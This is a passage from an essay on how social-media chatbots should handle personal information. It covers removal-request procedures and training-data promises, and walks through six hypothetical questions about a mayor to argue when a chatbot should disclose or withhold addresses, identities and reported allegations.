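Web search is one of two things that now serve much of the purpose the blocks did. It ended the invented murder story about the Norwegian father, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Search works well against made-up crimes, but it also makes real addresses easier to find.

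The other is a procedure for removal requests. OpenAI had a form for these in 2024, and The Decoder quoted its warning that a request "does not guarantee" removal. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the current version, which is open even to people without accounts. They can ask the company to keep particular information out of ChatGPT's answers without removing everything about them. OpenAI considers whether the person has a public role, whether the information is accurate and still relevant, how sensitive it is, and whether there is a public interest in it. Under those factors, Hood could have the bribery story removed while his record as mayor stayed available.

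This process is far better than blocking a name, but it's slow and demanding for someone whose address is in a busy thread. The person has to send proof of identity, links to the chats and detailed reasons. Somebody exposed in a stranger's private chat won't have a link and may never learn that it happened. OpenAI also says it can't independently investigate disputed facts, which is a problem for people in Turley's position, who have to prove that something never happened.

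Requests about training data take effect even later. In a settlement published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), an unnamed AI company told a complainant that it had not found their verified email address in its training data. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The promise doesn't cover models already in use or details that a chatbot fetches from the web.

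A chatbot in a feed needs a quicker safeguard for the most dangerous details. If the company withholds all private home addresses, Ruth Halloran doesn't have to prove anything about hers, and the company doesn't need a list of people who are afraid of being found, which would itself be worth stealing. Protecting pseudonyms does require a list, because software can't otherwise detect that Halloran's name must not appear beside Ledger Mouse. The company could block that combination and still let the chatbot discuss pharmacists called Ruth Halloran.

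The company also has to remove the existing reply. About 15% of the Grok replies in the study by Mei and colleagues could no longer be retrieved two days later. The researchers spot-checked the deleted replies and found that in most cases the post that had prompted Grok was gone too. The person who asks can apparently often make a reply disappear, and the person it exposes should be able to do at least as much. Hiding a reply while someone reviews the complaint would be reasonable, since a false complaint would hide only a chatbot's reply for a few hours.

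### Six questions about a mayor

Joan Tranter is a hypothetical mayor who has an official residence and also owns a house. She posts a photograph of a porch with a caption about a quiet weekend. Hundreds of people reply, many of them angry about newspaper reports that she steered a paving contract to her brother-in-law. Six people tag the platform's chatbot in their replies.

The first asks for her home address. The chatbot should refuse, even if the address is in a public register, because some people in this thread are furious with her and anyone can read the answer. It should also refuse someone who claims to be her cousin.

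The refusal makes things harder for people with a good reason to want an address. A person suing Tranter has to get the legal papers to her, and if the chatbot won't help, someone without a lawyer may not know what to do next. The chatbot can at least explain whom to ask. ChatGPT's suggestions to Sherman included courts, lawyers and process servers, who deliver legal papers. Using them takes time and often money. The delay might be dangerous for a woman who needs a protective order served on a violent former partner, and she has a better claim to an address than almost anyone. But he could tell the chatbot the same story about her, and the chatbot, unlike a court, couldn't check which of them was lying.

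A reporter may have a different reason for asking, such as a rule that the mayor must live inside the city. The chatbot can summarize any published findings about whether the mayor does, without naming the street. If nobody has investigated, the reporter will have to search the property records herself. The public loses something if she gives up, but a few hours of work can usually prevent that.

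The next user asks how to contact the mayor's office. The chatbot should give the number and link to the city's website. OpenAI's Model Spec rightly counts refusing such a request on privacy grounds as an error, because people need to be able to complain to their mayor. The chatbot should look up the number on the city's website when it answers, because otherwise somebody like Fernando may start getting the calls.

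Giving the office's number to an angry crowd could still jam the line and expose a receptionist to a day of abuse. A public office has to accept some of this, but if people in the thread are making threats, the chatbot could offer the office's web form instead. It should also be careful with officials in very small towns and with self-employed people, who may work from home.

Someone else asks where Mayor Tranter's official residence is. The chatbot can answer if the city publicly identifies the building. People have protested outside official residences for centuries, and Meta allows users to post the addresses. But Tranter's children may sleep there, and a city mansion is probably less secure than the White House. Some mayors also decline the official residence and live in their own homes, so a careless answer could mistake a mayor's private home for the official residence and reveal its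 address. The chatbot should therefore rely only on an official source and not say whether she is there tonight.

A fourth user has noticed an anonymous account that praises everything Tranter does, and asks the chatbot if Tranter runs it. The chatbot should decline to guess. Even systems built to identify people make wrong matches, and a wrong match here would be a public accusation of deceit. The chatbot also has to decline in the same way when the guess is mistaken. If it said "no" to every wrong name, people could keep guessing names and take the first refusal to answer as a yes.

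There's a serious argument on the other side that a mayor who secretly praises herself is misleading voters, and anonymity was never meant to help her do that. If she has admitted it, or a newspaper has published evidence for it, the chatbot should say so and link to the source. An activist group's claim about a private person's account isn't enough. This brings back a version of the exception for published information, but only for how officials use their position. It would not have permitted the release of Dahl's name.

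The fifth question is about the paving contract. The chatbot should answer it by summarizing what the newspapers reported, what Tranter said in reply and whether any investigation has finished. Refusing would protect her reputation by withholding information that voters need. She can't reasonably expect privacy about how she awards public contracts.

Turley and Hood would have reason to object, since chatbots have invented this kind of scandal. An accusation in an angry thread will also spread faster than any correction. The chatbot should therefore make only claims it can support with a link, and the company's software should check that each linked article exists and is about this Joan Tranter. That would have caught the invented *Washington Post* article. It won't catch a real article that is wrong, and many readers won't click the link to find out. News has long had these problems, and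 it would be worse for the chatbot to say nothing about a mayor's conduct.

The last user just likes the photograph and asks where that lovely porch is. As with the mailbox question, the chatbot should talk about the porch without locating it, because Tranter's caption suggests that she is there now, possibly at home. If she had posted a picture of a famous bridge, the chatbot could name it, unless people in the thread were discussing how to catch her alone.

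Journalists work out where pictures were taken to check war footage and to expose officials who lie about their movements. If the city had flooded that weekend and Tranter had claimed to be directing the rescue, reporters would have had a good reason to find the porch. But they would only have needed to name the town, and they could have waited until Monday, after she had gone back to work, without weakening the story.
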